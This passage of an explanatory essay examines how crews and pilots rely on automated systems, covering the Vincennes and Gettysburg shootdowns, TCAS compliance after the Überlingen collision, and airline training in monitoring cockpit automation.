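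| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |

Some of the crew may have misremembered when they heard about a descent, since the tapes show the aircraft descending only after the missiles had struck. But several people remembered hearing about a descent before Rogers fired.

Vincennes had told its headquarters that it would engage the aircraft at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but Rogers held off at that distance because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. An officer had also called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers had raised a hand in acknowledgment. When the aircraft was about ten miles away, still silent and supposedly diving, Rogers turned the firing key.

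### Whom the crew trusted

Kahn and colleagues regard the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to take this in. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, gives almost the opposite account. She writes that Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much to object, partly because the interface was so complex. Before the inquiry reported, Rogers, the captain, had similarly said that information from the system suggested an Iranian fighter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*.

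The inquiry contradicts both accounts of what Aegis did. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, which was a matter for human judgment. The system showed a climbing aircraft with a Mode III signal. This was consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft had used the same mode and flown in commercial air lanes. A sailor, not Aegis, labeled the aircraft an F-14 on the screen, so anyone who believed the label was trusting a colleague.

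The officer who advised Rogers on air defence also trusted colleagues, and passed on their report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout directly ahead, which showed it climbing. The officer later explained, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers in turn depended on the adviser, because the large screens could not show altitude in real time and Rogers was mostly watching the boats. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been the only information available.

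This was closer to under-reliance than to a commission error, because Aegis had made no wrong recommendation for the crew to follow. But the adviser didn't look at the altitude readout, so nobody weighed it and rejected it, as under-reliance usually implies. A habit of checking colleagues' reports against Aegis might have helped, but training the crew to doubt the system would not have.

Even that might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought no single correction would have, since an aircraft the crew could not identify would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and was still flying towards the ship. But General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. They also disagreed about how much checking to expect. Crist wanted to censure the adviser for not confirming the report. Crowe replied that a crew cannot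 double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, and had the censure withdrawn.

### What crews learned before 1988

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Vincennes case that people can misread a system even after being trained to be sceptical of it. But the manual they quote appeared three years after the shootdown, and they quote nothing earlier. The manual is therefore not evidence of what the crew had learned, and its author may have been reacting to the shootdown.

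The inquiry's list of the ship's exercises is better evidence. It covers refresher training in late 1987, two fleet exercises in early 1988 and four days of practice in the Philippines that May. The crew rehearsed attacks by missiles, aircraft and small boats, and tested their understanding of the rules of engagement three times. One exercise resembled the problem of 3 July in that the crew had to pick out attacking aircraft among many others, including ordinary traffic around an American air base. The findings describe no exercise in which the system's data or a colleague's report was deliberately wrong. The public version leaves the section on the ship's combat systems doctrine blank, so it doesn't show whether there was written guidance about doubting Aegis.

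The crew's preparation also had gaps, although the ship was officially in the highest state of readiness. The Navy sent Vincennes to the Gulf at short notice, and the ship missed part of its second fleet exercise and two more that it would normally have completed. Captain Rogers had moved the most experienced air-defence officer to the seat beside his own, and that officer's replacement had not finished the formal qualification. Crist thought this removed a check on the operators' reports.

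Part of the contrast with Patriot therefore holds for 1988. The Navy already left identification and firing to people, and a person made every important decision on Vincennes. But nobody has shown that the Navy also taught them to be sceptical. A doctrine that leaves decisions to the crew does not by itself teach them to judge the evidence.

Accident counts cannot show which approach is safer. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and Aegis ships shot down the airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. Even if both services had run exactly the same risk, four accidents would have had a five-in-eight chance of splitting unevenly between them. The counts also leave out how many aircraft each service tracked and how often crews rightly held fire. The missions also differ, because an Aegis crew is often defending its own ship, which may make it quicker to shoot, whatever its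 training.

A comparison within the Navy casts more doubt on training as the main explanation. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat because of its path, its lack of radar signals, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the behavior of earlier flights. Two of the crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. The Sides had an easier problem, because it was not fighting the boats and the aircraft was not heading for it. Still, two ships of the same service reached opposite conclusions within minutes, which suggests that the situation mattered a good deal.

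### Displays, stress and TADMUS

The first remedies mostly concerned equipment and operators' fitness for the job. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also proposed a new procedure in which a senior air-defence officer would confirm or reject any important report that arrived just before the captain had to fire.

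Crist suggested that the Navy study how stress affects people who run complex warships, and build measures of human performance into its battle simulations. The Navy took up the subject in a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Kahn and colleagues note that the programme's studies of Vincennes pointed to causes other than automation bias, including the design of the Aegis interface, framing errors and confirmation bias. A framing error comes from the way a problem is first presented, and confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. On Vincennes, the early call of "F-14" framed the problem, and the crew did little to question later reports that fitted it. During the inquiry, two Navy medical officers had offered a similar explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

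One product of the programme was a decision support system, described by Morrison, Kelly and colleagues in 1996, that was meant to help people use the first decision aid. A better display can put the altitude where a busy officer will see it, but officers need practice as a team to learn to question a shouted report. Kahn and colleagues give no measurements of how teams performed after TADMUS training, so we cannot tell from their account whether the programme made crews any better at questioning such reports.

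### Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. Both aircraft had appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown", and its crew mistook them for enemy anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing such missiles and drones at the ships that night.

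For weeks, the ship had had intermittent faults in its IFF system and in Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. A radar plane overhead was also having trouble with its radar. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that, according to a Navy officer, the IFF problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

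But the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that the IFF system was down, The Washington Times (2025) reports. The investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Observers on the ship also thought that all friendly aircraft had landed.

What a missing reply means depends on whether the IFF system is working. Suppose that nine in ten incoming tracks are friendly, that a working system gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply. A track that doesn't reply is then about 92% likely to be a missile, just above the 90% threshold for firing in the earlier example. If the system is broken, a missing reply is not evidence either way, and the chance of a missile is still 10%. A crew that didn't know about the fault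 could therefore reason well and still be badly wrong. The manual's general warning that IFF may fail doesn't help much, because operators need to know whether it has failed tonight. That depends more on the handover between watches than on the curriculum.

The training faults were different. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not step in to correct one another. Gettysburg ran the group's air defence but had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. An official on the group's staff complained that they had rushed through a list of exercises before the deployment, with no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

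In the investigators' view, people in the group had enough information to prevent the error and, unlike the crew of Vincennes, enough time. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that these people "failed to apply formal forceful backup, as expected, trained on, and certified". After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", the officer running the group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the ship's equipment was deficient and its watchstanders were not adequately trained or proficient.

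A working IFF system would probably have prevented the shootdown by showing the jets as friendly. A crew that knew about the fault, or that asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air, might also have prevented it. The broken equipment made the error possible, and poor handover and teamwork allowed it to lead to a launch.

Backup of this kind is close to what Crowe had asked for after Vincennes. By 2024 the Navy taught it and certified crews in it, whether or not the idea came from that inquiry, but crews did not reliably provide it. Both ships had met formal standards shortly before they fired on the wrong aircraft, which suggests that certification does not measure whether people will challenge a report or an order during an attack. The crews also made opposite mistakes about the machine, as the Vincennes crew overlooked accurate data and the Gettysburg crew believed a blank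 from a faulty system.

The Navy relieved Gettysburg's captain the following month, whereas in 1988 it had disciplined nobody. TWZ reports that it has also begun 15 initiatives in its combat training organisation. Because the Navy is also repairing the IFF software, a fall in misidentifications would not show that the new training had worked. To test the training, it would have to give crews faulty data in a simulator and count how often they notice.

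## Collision avoidance: pilots taught to obey the machine

Patriot and Aegis crews have to judge whether a machine's picture of the sky is right. Airline pilots have a simpler rule for responding to the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a cockpit computer that large airliners must carry. When TCAS instructs them to climb or descend, they must start within seconds, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to do the opposite. The rule became firm only after a 2002 collision that killed 71 people, and radar recordings suggest that many pilots still don't fully follow it.

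### How TCAS chooses a command

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Once a second it queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio units that reply with the aircraft's altitude. Cleveland (2013), in *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display*, describes how the computer uses the replies. The sequence is roughly this:

1. The computer measures the distance to the other aircraft and how fast that distance is shrinking. Dividing the first by the second gives the approximate time until the two are closest. Two airliners flying straight at each other at 450 knots close by a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so at nine miles they have 36 seconds left.
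2. It checks whether the aircraft will also be close in altitude.
3. If they will, the crew first hears "Traffic, traffic". This *traffic advisory* is a cue to get ready, and pilots should not manoeuvre on it alone.
4. If the danger remains, the crew gets a *resolution advisory*, a command to change or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The computer projects how far apart the aircraft would pass after a climb and after a descent, picks a direction, and then picks a rate that gives enough separation. An ordinary climb or descend command calls for 1,500 feet a minute. It comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, with more warning at high altitude.
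5. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers exchange their choices by radio, so that when one crew gets a command to climb, the other gets a command to descend.

On most aircraft the pilot then disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand, so TCAS is a decision aid, even though its advice sounds like an order.

### Why obeying makes sense

Obeying an aid is best when it is more accurate than the person and there is no time to check it. The *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), published by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, argues that TCAS meets both conditions. (ACAS is the general name for systems like TCAS.) A controller has to notice the conflict, think of a solution and communicate it over a busy radio channel, whereas TCAS produces its command in less than a second. TCAS also gets more precise altitudes, every second and in steps as small as 25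 feet, while a controller's screen at the time updated every four to ten seconds in steps of 100 feet. For a climbing or descending aircraft, the altitude on the screen could be 500 feet out of date.

Pilots also have a reason to obey that has no equivalent in the military cases: the commands given to the two aircraft are coordinated. In one incident in the bulletin, two aircraft were approaching each other at the same height, and each would have moved about 300 feet if both crews had obeyed. The table shows the resulting gap if the first crew is told to climb and the second crew obeys a command to descend.

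| What the first crew does | What the second crew does | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs 300 feet, as commanded | Descends 300 feet | 600 feet |
| Stays level | Descends 300 feet | 300 feet |
| Descends 300 feet | Descends 300 feet | None |

When one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, a crew that ignores its command halves the gap the two manoeuvres would create, and a crew that does the opposite removes it. Descending might have been an equally good choice for the first crew at the start, but once the other crew is descending, climbing is the right choice because the other crew is relying on it, much as drivers need to agree on a side of the road. A pilot who replaces the command with a manoeuvre that seems better can therefore increase the danger.

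The rule has exceptions. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2020) lets pilots decline an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and gives stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS. Pilots who cannot comply should still not move in the opposite direction to the advisory. The bulletin describes two crews who received climb commands while already at their aircraft's maximum permitted altitude. One managed to climb only 100 feet, which still helped. The other decided it couldn't climb and descended towards an aircraft that was correctly descending too.

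A good command can look wrong to the pilot. Cleveland explains that the cockpit display emphasises how near other aircraft are, while the computer's commands depend mainly on closing speed and time, which the display does not show. The thresholds also change with altitude. One American pilot complained in a safety report about being told to descend "into an airplane that is clearly descending". The display's bearings are also imprecise, typically off by five degrees and at most by about 15, so an aircraft the crew can see through the window may not be the one that set off the alarm.

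### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev 154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was working two stations while a colleague rested. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend with less than a minute left. A few seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

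The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, but the captain was already following the controller, who then repeated the instruction to descend. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any commands. The Tupolev's crew did not report theirs, and the controller missed the Boeing crew's report, which came only seconds before the collision. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board (bottom row of the table).

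This was under-reliance by the Tupolev's crew, but the official guidance of the time partly allowed it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the rules for aviation, told pilots to follow advisories but also let them use their best judgment. The Tupolev's operations manual treated lookout and the controller's instructions as the main protection against collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. In their 2004 report, the German investigators criticised the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory. They also blamed the late warning from the ground and the Swiss company for tolerating having only one controller on duty at night.

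EUROCONTROL already knew of the danger and was preparing its July 2002 bulletin when the collision happened. In two of the bulletin's seven incidents, a crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted a TCAS advisory. In another, the crews of a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 could see each other's aircraft, and the 747's pilot ignored a TCAS command to climb and passed a reported ten metres beneath the DC-10. The pilot was following the airline's procedures, which at the time gave visual manoeuvres priority over TCAS, so a course in obeying TCAS would have contradicted them.

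EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a safety letter published four months after the collision, told crews to follow the advisory and notify the controller as soon as possible. ICAO tightened its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre against the advisory. A controller who hears that a crew is responding to TCAS must not instruct that aircraft to change its path until the crew reports returning to its clearance.

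Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1 is better at reversing a command when the other aircraft is moving the wrong way, and it replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". According to IATA and EUROCONTROL, some pilots had responded to the old command by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed down. Those pilots were trying to obey, so clearer wording addressed the problem more directly than more training would have.

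### What the radar recorded

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, EUROCONTROL analysts Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings to measure how often pilots followed the rule. They analysed a year of traffic over the busiest part of Europe, more than nine million flight hours, and collected the messages that aircraft send to the ground when TCAS issues a resolution advisory (RA). This gave them 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not judge compliance in 144 of these because the messages left out the vertical speed that the crew had to avoid.

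The study's strict method compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed the advisory required. By this measure, pilots followed 38% of advisories correctly and responded too weakly to 24%. In 34% of cases, the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction to the command. FlightGlobal reported almost the same figures from the study's first edition, and the international associations of pilots and controllers called the trend "alarming".

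The figure for opposite responses is misleading because eight seconds is too short for some pilots who are obeying the command. ICAO's standard allows five seconds to react, then expects an acceleration of a quarter of the force of gravity. At that acceleration, a level aircraft needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet a minute, so a pilot who follows the standard exactly would take 8.1 seconds. The problem is worse for "Level off" commands, which made up about two-thirds of the sample. Aircraft that received them were often climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute. A pilot who had been climbing at that rate and followed the standard would still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds, and could appear to be disobeying. Of the 348 responses that the strict method counted as opposite, 315 were to "Level off" commands.

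Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method, which checks whether the aircraft's vertical speed was changing as it should, given the reaction time and the limit on acceleration. The table shows the results of both methods, with the second split by type of command.

| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Second method | Second method, climb or descend | Second method, level off |
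|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 31% | 65% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% | 39% | 28% |
| No measurable response | Not separated | 9% | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Almost no responses count as opposite under the second method. Michalski and Drozdowski say that deciding between the methods would require data from the aircraft themselves, but they suspect that the strict one overcounts. The claim that a third of pilots fly the wrong way is therefore probably false. The results for climb and descend commands, the kind given at Überlingen, are more worrying because they are poor by either method. In about a quarter of cases, the crew did the opposite or did nothing that the radar could detect. Slowness doesn't explain this, since the share was slightly higher among advisories still active after 12 seconds.

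Pilots may find "Level off" easier to obey because it usually matches what they already plan to do. TCAS does not take into account the altitude the controller has assigned, so it often issues this command to a crew that is climbing fast and about to level off anyway, 1,000 feet below another aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots in this position delay their response until they reach the assigned altitude. If so, some of the 65% were following their own plan rather than obeying TCAS. A climb or descend command is a better test of obedience because it requires the crew to depart from its clearance.

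Experience with "level off" commands may also teach pilots that it is safe to respond late, which no instructor would teach. When both aircraft would have levelled off safely anyway, the advisory is in effect a false alarm, and false alarms are the usual cause of disuse. A pilot who responds late in these cases sees that no harm follows.

The study provides better evidence about compliance than about safety. It describes itself as "not well placed" to determine directly whether poor responses reduce safety. Among close encounters, aircraft that followed a descend command passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 407 feet, compared with 60 feet for those that the strict method scored as opposite, but these averages come from only four and two cases, respectively. For "Level off" commands to climbing aircraft, the responses scored as opposite had the larger average gap, 872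 feet against 615, probably because many were late but harmless. In 84% of all the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory. Disobeying it may still have been dangerous, but could not have repeated the situation at Überlingen, because no second crew was following a matching command.

Radar data don't show why pilots responded as they did, and the study did not examine the reasons. It found that airline crews followed advisories more often than business jet crews (59% versus 40% by the second method). The difference is consistent with a benefit from airlines' regular simulator checks, but the aircraft and type of flying also differ. Compliance was low in the United States as well as Europe. In American monitoring data that Cleveland cites, only 50 to 60% of aircraft reached even 400 feet a minute when the command was for 1,500.

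### What pilots say

EUROCONTROL and IATA also ran a voluntary survey of pilots covering the five years to 2017, which about 3,800 pilots from at least 90 countries answered. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of the results, reports that 15% of the pilots who had received an advisory had taken part in at least one event in which the crew did not follow it. Pilots who had received several advisories could have followed most of them, so the analysts estimated that about 11% of advisories were not followed. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed*, a less detailed leaflet on the survey, instead gives 15% as the share of advisories not followed.

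Even so, the survey's 11% is far below the 62% that failed the strict radar test, probably mostly because the two studies counted failure differently. A pilot who began to climb, but too slowly, would fail the radar test but might honestly report in a survey that the crew had followed the command. In the second radar method, pilots did not respond or did the opposite in about 10% of cases, and they could hardly describe either as following the command. That figure is close to the survey's 11%, but the match may be partly luck, because the survey relied on volunteers' memories, covered much more of the world and included very short advisories, which the radar study left out.

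If this explanation is right, outright refusal is fairly uncommon, and the larger problem is that pilots obey weakly or late. They may not know they are doing so.

The most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft or was avoiding it by sight. Another 15% said the advisory had ended before they could respond, and 11% were close to the ground. The analysts judged that about 38% of the cases might have been legitimate, which would mean pilots disregarded roughly 7% of all advisories without good reason. They did not accept seeing the other aircraft as a good reason, because a pilot may be looking at the wrong one and cannot see what the other crew is about to do. American guidance has been more lenient, letting crews decline an advisory when they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can stay clear of it.

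Pilots have some reason to trust their eyes. Nearly half of the advisories that crews did not follow came below 3,000 feet, where aircraft often fly close together on purpose and a crew may know more than TCAS does. Such a pilot is trying to discriminate, in the sense used earlier, between good and bad advice. But pilots cannot easily tell when they have misidentified an aircraft, and the other crew may already be maneuvering. Trust in sight also does not fully explain why crews ignore advisories, because compliance with climb commands was no better at high altitude, where aircraft are harder to see in time.

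Most pilots have almost no chance to learn from real advisories, since only 36% of those surveyed had received one in five years. They learn how to respond mainly in recurrent training, where the survey found gaps. Simulator sessions covered a *crossing* advisory, which directs the pilot to climb or descend through the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Pilots whose instructors did not warn them of an upcoming advisory seemed to respond better in real flight. This is the survey's most useful finding for instructors, but it is a correlation based on pilots' own reports, and airlines that use surprise advisories may also train better in other ways.

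### A course tested in a simulator

Researchers at Georgia Tech tested training more directly. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) summarises a series of experiments in which airline pilots flew a simulator with a working TCAS while an air traffic controller directed them as part of a busy stream of arrivals into Dallas–Fort Worth. The experimenters urged the pilots to use their best judgment, so they were free to disagree with TCAS. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted, but Pritchett and Fleming count full compliance in only 68% of the runs.

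The course that Fleming and Pritchett (2013) describe in *Examining an improved pilot training program for TCAS* combined two methods. In demonstration-based training, pilots watch examples of good and bad responses. In event-based training, they fly situations that the instructor designed to require a particular skill. Ordinary courses tend to present an advisory as an isolated event. Fleming and Pritchett (2015), in *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, instead linked the cockpit to a simulated control centre, so that trainees sometimes received one instruction from the controller and a different one from TCAS, as the Tupolev's crew had.

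Eighteen pilots took the course and then flew 12 traffic events. The researchers compared them with 16 pilots who had not taken it. Trained pilots were quicker to disconnect the autopilot and begin complying, and they complied more when the controller's information conflicted with TCAS. Across all the events, however, the share of each advisory they spent complying did not change significantly. It averaged near 97%, so it had little room to rise.

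The course also made pilots' responses gentler, as Fleming, Pritchett and colleagues (2013) report in *Reducing Aggressive Responses to TCAS*. Pilots can respond to an advisory too forcefully. *TCAS pilot training issues*, a bulletin from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, describes an airliner whose pilot reached a descent rate of 12,100 feet a minute in response to one. The manoeuvre injured 21 people, four of them seriously. A course that only taught pilots to "always follow the advisory" might encourage such reactions.

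These results are encouraging but limited. The trained and untrained pilots flew in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the improvement. All of them knew they were in a study and probably expected something to happen, unlike a crew that has not had an advisory for five years. The experiments also don't show how long the improvement would last. Still, training did better than adding information to the traffic display, which had no significant effect.

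### Better training or an automatic response

The same researchers also let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Full compliance rose, but the share of time in compliance fell sharply in crossing climbs. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance* reports that pilots switched the automatic response off in some of the same situations in which pilots had not complied by hand, which likely explains the fall. A crossing climb looks dangerous because the aircraft first has to climb towards the other one's altitude, and a pilot who distrusts the command can disconnect the autopilot as easily as ignore a spoken one. The paper also warns that the autopilot may not be in a suitable mode for returning to normal traffic afterwards.

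Airbus sells a system that responds to advisories automatically, and supports it by citing EUROCONTROL findings that crews fail to follow more than 40% of advisories correctly. It also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace. If that function removes unnecessary "Level off" commands, it could reduce the false alarms that teach pilots to respond late. Pilots can get part of the same benefit by slowing their climb or descent themselves. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the controllers' and pilots' federations, asks them to slow to 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet before levelling off.

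In their appeal, the federations put more weight on training and ask airlines to concentrate recurrent sessions on the known mistakes. But the federations also tell pilots whose aircraft can respond automatically to leave the autopilot connected and watch it closely. This changes the pilot's job from accepting advice to supervising the autopilot, and gives pilots less practice at flying the manoeuvre themselves.

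The two remedies suit different failures. An autopilot should be good at correcting weak, late and violent responses, because doing so takes precision more than judgment. If it corrected all of these, but crews overrode it whenever they now do nothing or go the wrong way, compliance as measured by the second radar method would rise from 55% to about 90%. The remaining 10% would include crews who distrust the command or think they can see the other aircraft. Practice with conflicting instructions and crossing manoeuvres is aimed at those crews, who need it even if the autopilot can fly the response.

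Airlines can also tell pilots how well they responded to an advisory. IATA and EUROCONTROL recommend that safety staff check flight recorder data after every advisory and, if the response was poor, replay the flight with the crew and a training captain. This would suit pilots who respond weakly without realising it, because the cockpit gives no indication afterwards that they were too slow.

EUROCONTROL's figures do not show whether any of this has worked. The radar recordings date from before October 2020, and in March 2025 EUROCONTROL's online summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, still referred readers to the 2022 edition. That edition found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but it did not separate Airbuses with the automatic response from those without it. A fairer test of Airbus's argument would compare those two groups, using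 crews from the same airline and the same simulator course.

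## Flight deck automation: pilots taught to take back control

Airline pilots learn to follow a TCAS command at once, but to keep checking most other cockpit automation and take over when it does something they did not intend. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight management computer can together fly most of a route from a plan the crew has typed in. These systems act rather than advise, so using them is mostly supervisory control. Cockpits also contain decision aids in the strict sense, such as a message that reports an engine fire and leaves the crew to decide whether to shut the engine down.

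### From programming the computer to flying the aircraft

American Airlines' training on the Boeing 767 emphasised the flight computer in the early 1990s, according to a pilot hired in 1991 who posted in the online forum thread *Children of Magenta*. Crews on the similar 757 complained that "building the approach" in the computer distracted from safe flying, because both pilots could end up looking down at the keys close to the airport. The pilot dates this emphasis to the years before December 1995, when an American 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, after its crew accepted a late change of approach and selected the wrong radio beacon in the computer. One forum post is weak evidence about a whole curriculum, but the airline soon acted as if it had such a problem.

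In 1996 American Airlines asked Warren Vanderburgh, one of its pilots and a former Air Force Top Gun winner, to look into accidents, incidents and violations that seemed to come from "automation dependency", according to Air Facts Journal's *Stepping down in automation* (2020). This led to his April 1997 lecture, "Children of the Magenta Line", named after the colour cockpit screens use for the programmed route. In it he warned above all against reprogramming the flight computer when time is short and the workload is high, according to Aviation Week's *Training Video from AA*.

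Vanderburgh taught pilots to think of automation in levels. At the highest level, the computer steers the aircraft along the programmed route. One level down, the autopilot holds a heading, altitude and speed that the pilot sets with knobs. At the lowest level, the pilot flies by hand. If a controller changes the runway when the aircraft is ten miles out, reprogramming the route could occupy one pilot, and often both, for the next minute, while turning the heading knob takes a second or two. The pilot should therefore step down a level and return to the higher one when there is time.

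By then airlines had been teaching *crew resource management*, training in how to use everyone and everything on the flight deck, for more than a decade. It grew out of accidents in which one pilot noticed a problem but did not press the point or could not get the captain to listen. The training teaches captains to invite challenges and junior pilots to make them. With automation, one pilot flies while the other programs, and either may say that the aircraft is not doing what they had agreed.

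The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert about manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *If pilots focus on flight path management instead of on automation…*. The alert encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. Also in 2013, a working group of authorities, companies and researchers recommended in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* that every airline have a clear policy on managing the flight path.

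*Flightpath Management* (2022) is the FAA's current advice, a circular that airlines do not have to follow. Its main change is to make the aircraft's path and speed the subject of training, whatever is controlling them. The FAA argues that a policy about automation alone can shift responsibility for the path from the pilots to the machine. It also advises against rigid levels like Vanderburgh's. Pilots can switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight director (bars on the display that show where to steer) on and off separately, so many of the combinations do not fit on one scale. For example, a pilot may fly by hand without the flight director but leave the autothrottle on.

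The FAA wants airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and possibly an entire flight. It says the captain should decide when, after considering the weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. It advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on flying by hand at night, and against monthly quotas that have no scientific support.

### What pilots are told to watch, check and say

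At any time, one pilot is the *pilot flying*, who remains responsible for controlling the aircraft's path even when the autopilot is on. The other is the *pilot monitoring*. The industry used to call this role the "pilot not flying", a term that didn't mention the duty to monitor.

Both pilots should compare the aircraft's actual path and speed with what they expect, from the moment it starts to taxi. They watch the flight instruments, settings such as the flaps, and the *mode annunciations*, a line of text on the display that shows which automatic modes are active. An autopilot holding an altitude can look much like one about to leave it, and the annunciations show the difference. Pilots should read them after every change they make on the autopilot's control panel and after any distraction. The FAA also tells pilots to keep "mentally flying the aircraft" while the autopilot or the other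 pilot controls it.

For entries in the flight computer, some airlines use a four-step routine: confirm the entry with the other pilot, activate it, monitor what the aircraft does, and intervene if that is not what the crew planned. The FAA also asks for *reasonableness checks*, in which pilots compare the computer's figures with a rule of thumb, often three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent. If the computer's plan starts a 30,000-foot descent only 50 miles before its end, rather than about 90, something is probably wrong. A crew at the gate can look for the cause of a discrepancy, but when a crew is in the air with little time left, the FAA suggests falling back on a simpler and more conservative choice. These checks catch only large errors, but they are quick enough to do on every flight.

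The rules for speaking up are the most precise. In the FAA's example of an aircraft that is too high on its approach, they work like this:

1. The pilot monitoring calls the deviation: "One dot high."
2. The pilot flying answers "Correcting" and returns to the path.
3. If the pilot flying does not respond to two successive challenges, the pilot monitoring says "I have control, going around", takes the controls and climbs away.

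The Navy's "forceful backup" has the same purpose, but on the flight deck a junior pilot knows in advance what to say and how many times to say it before acting.

Crews also announce changes of automatic mode, although airlines differ on which ones. The FAA reports that calling out every change works well until the workload rises, when crews sometimes drop the calls. Some airlines therefore ask for a call only when a change is unexpected or comes at a critical moment, such as an abandoned landing. This saves effort, but it relies on crews noticing unexpected changes.

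Pilots also have to judge when to leave the automation alone, and three of the FAA's examples call for different responses. In the first, the pilot expects a level right turn, but the aircraft starts rolling left and pitching up, so the pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle. In the second, the automatic descent is not following the intended path, so the pilot selects a simpler automatic mode. In the third, the aircraft is slightly low and slow when a wind-shear warning sounds and the automation switches to its escape commands. The pilot decides not to interfere, whereas a pilot taught only to switch off the automation when in doubt would wrongly disconnect it.

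### The false engine fire

Pilots can know that a warning needs checking and still not check it, as Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues at NASA and the University of Illinois showed in the 1990s. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert display showed a false engine fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indications of a fire were available, but nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

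This was a commission error, but not necessarily a result of blind faith. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt their own grasp of the situation before they doubt the machine. Pilots may also reason that losing a healthy engine is less dangerous than ignoring a real fire, although that would not explain why they did not check the other indications first. Pilots who trust the display too much need training in how it fails, while those who have lost track of the flight need practice in staying involved.

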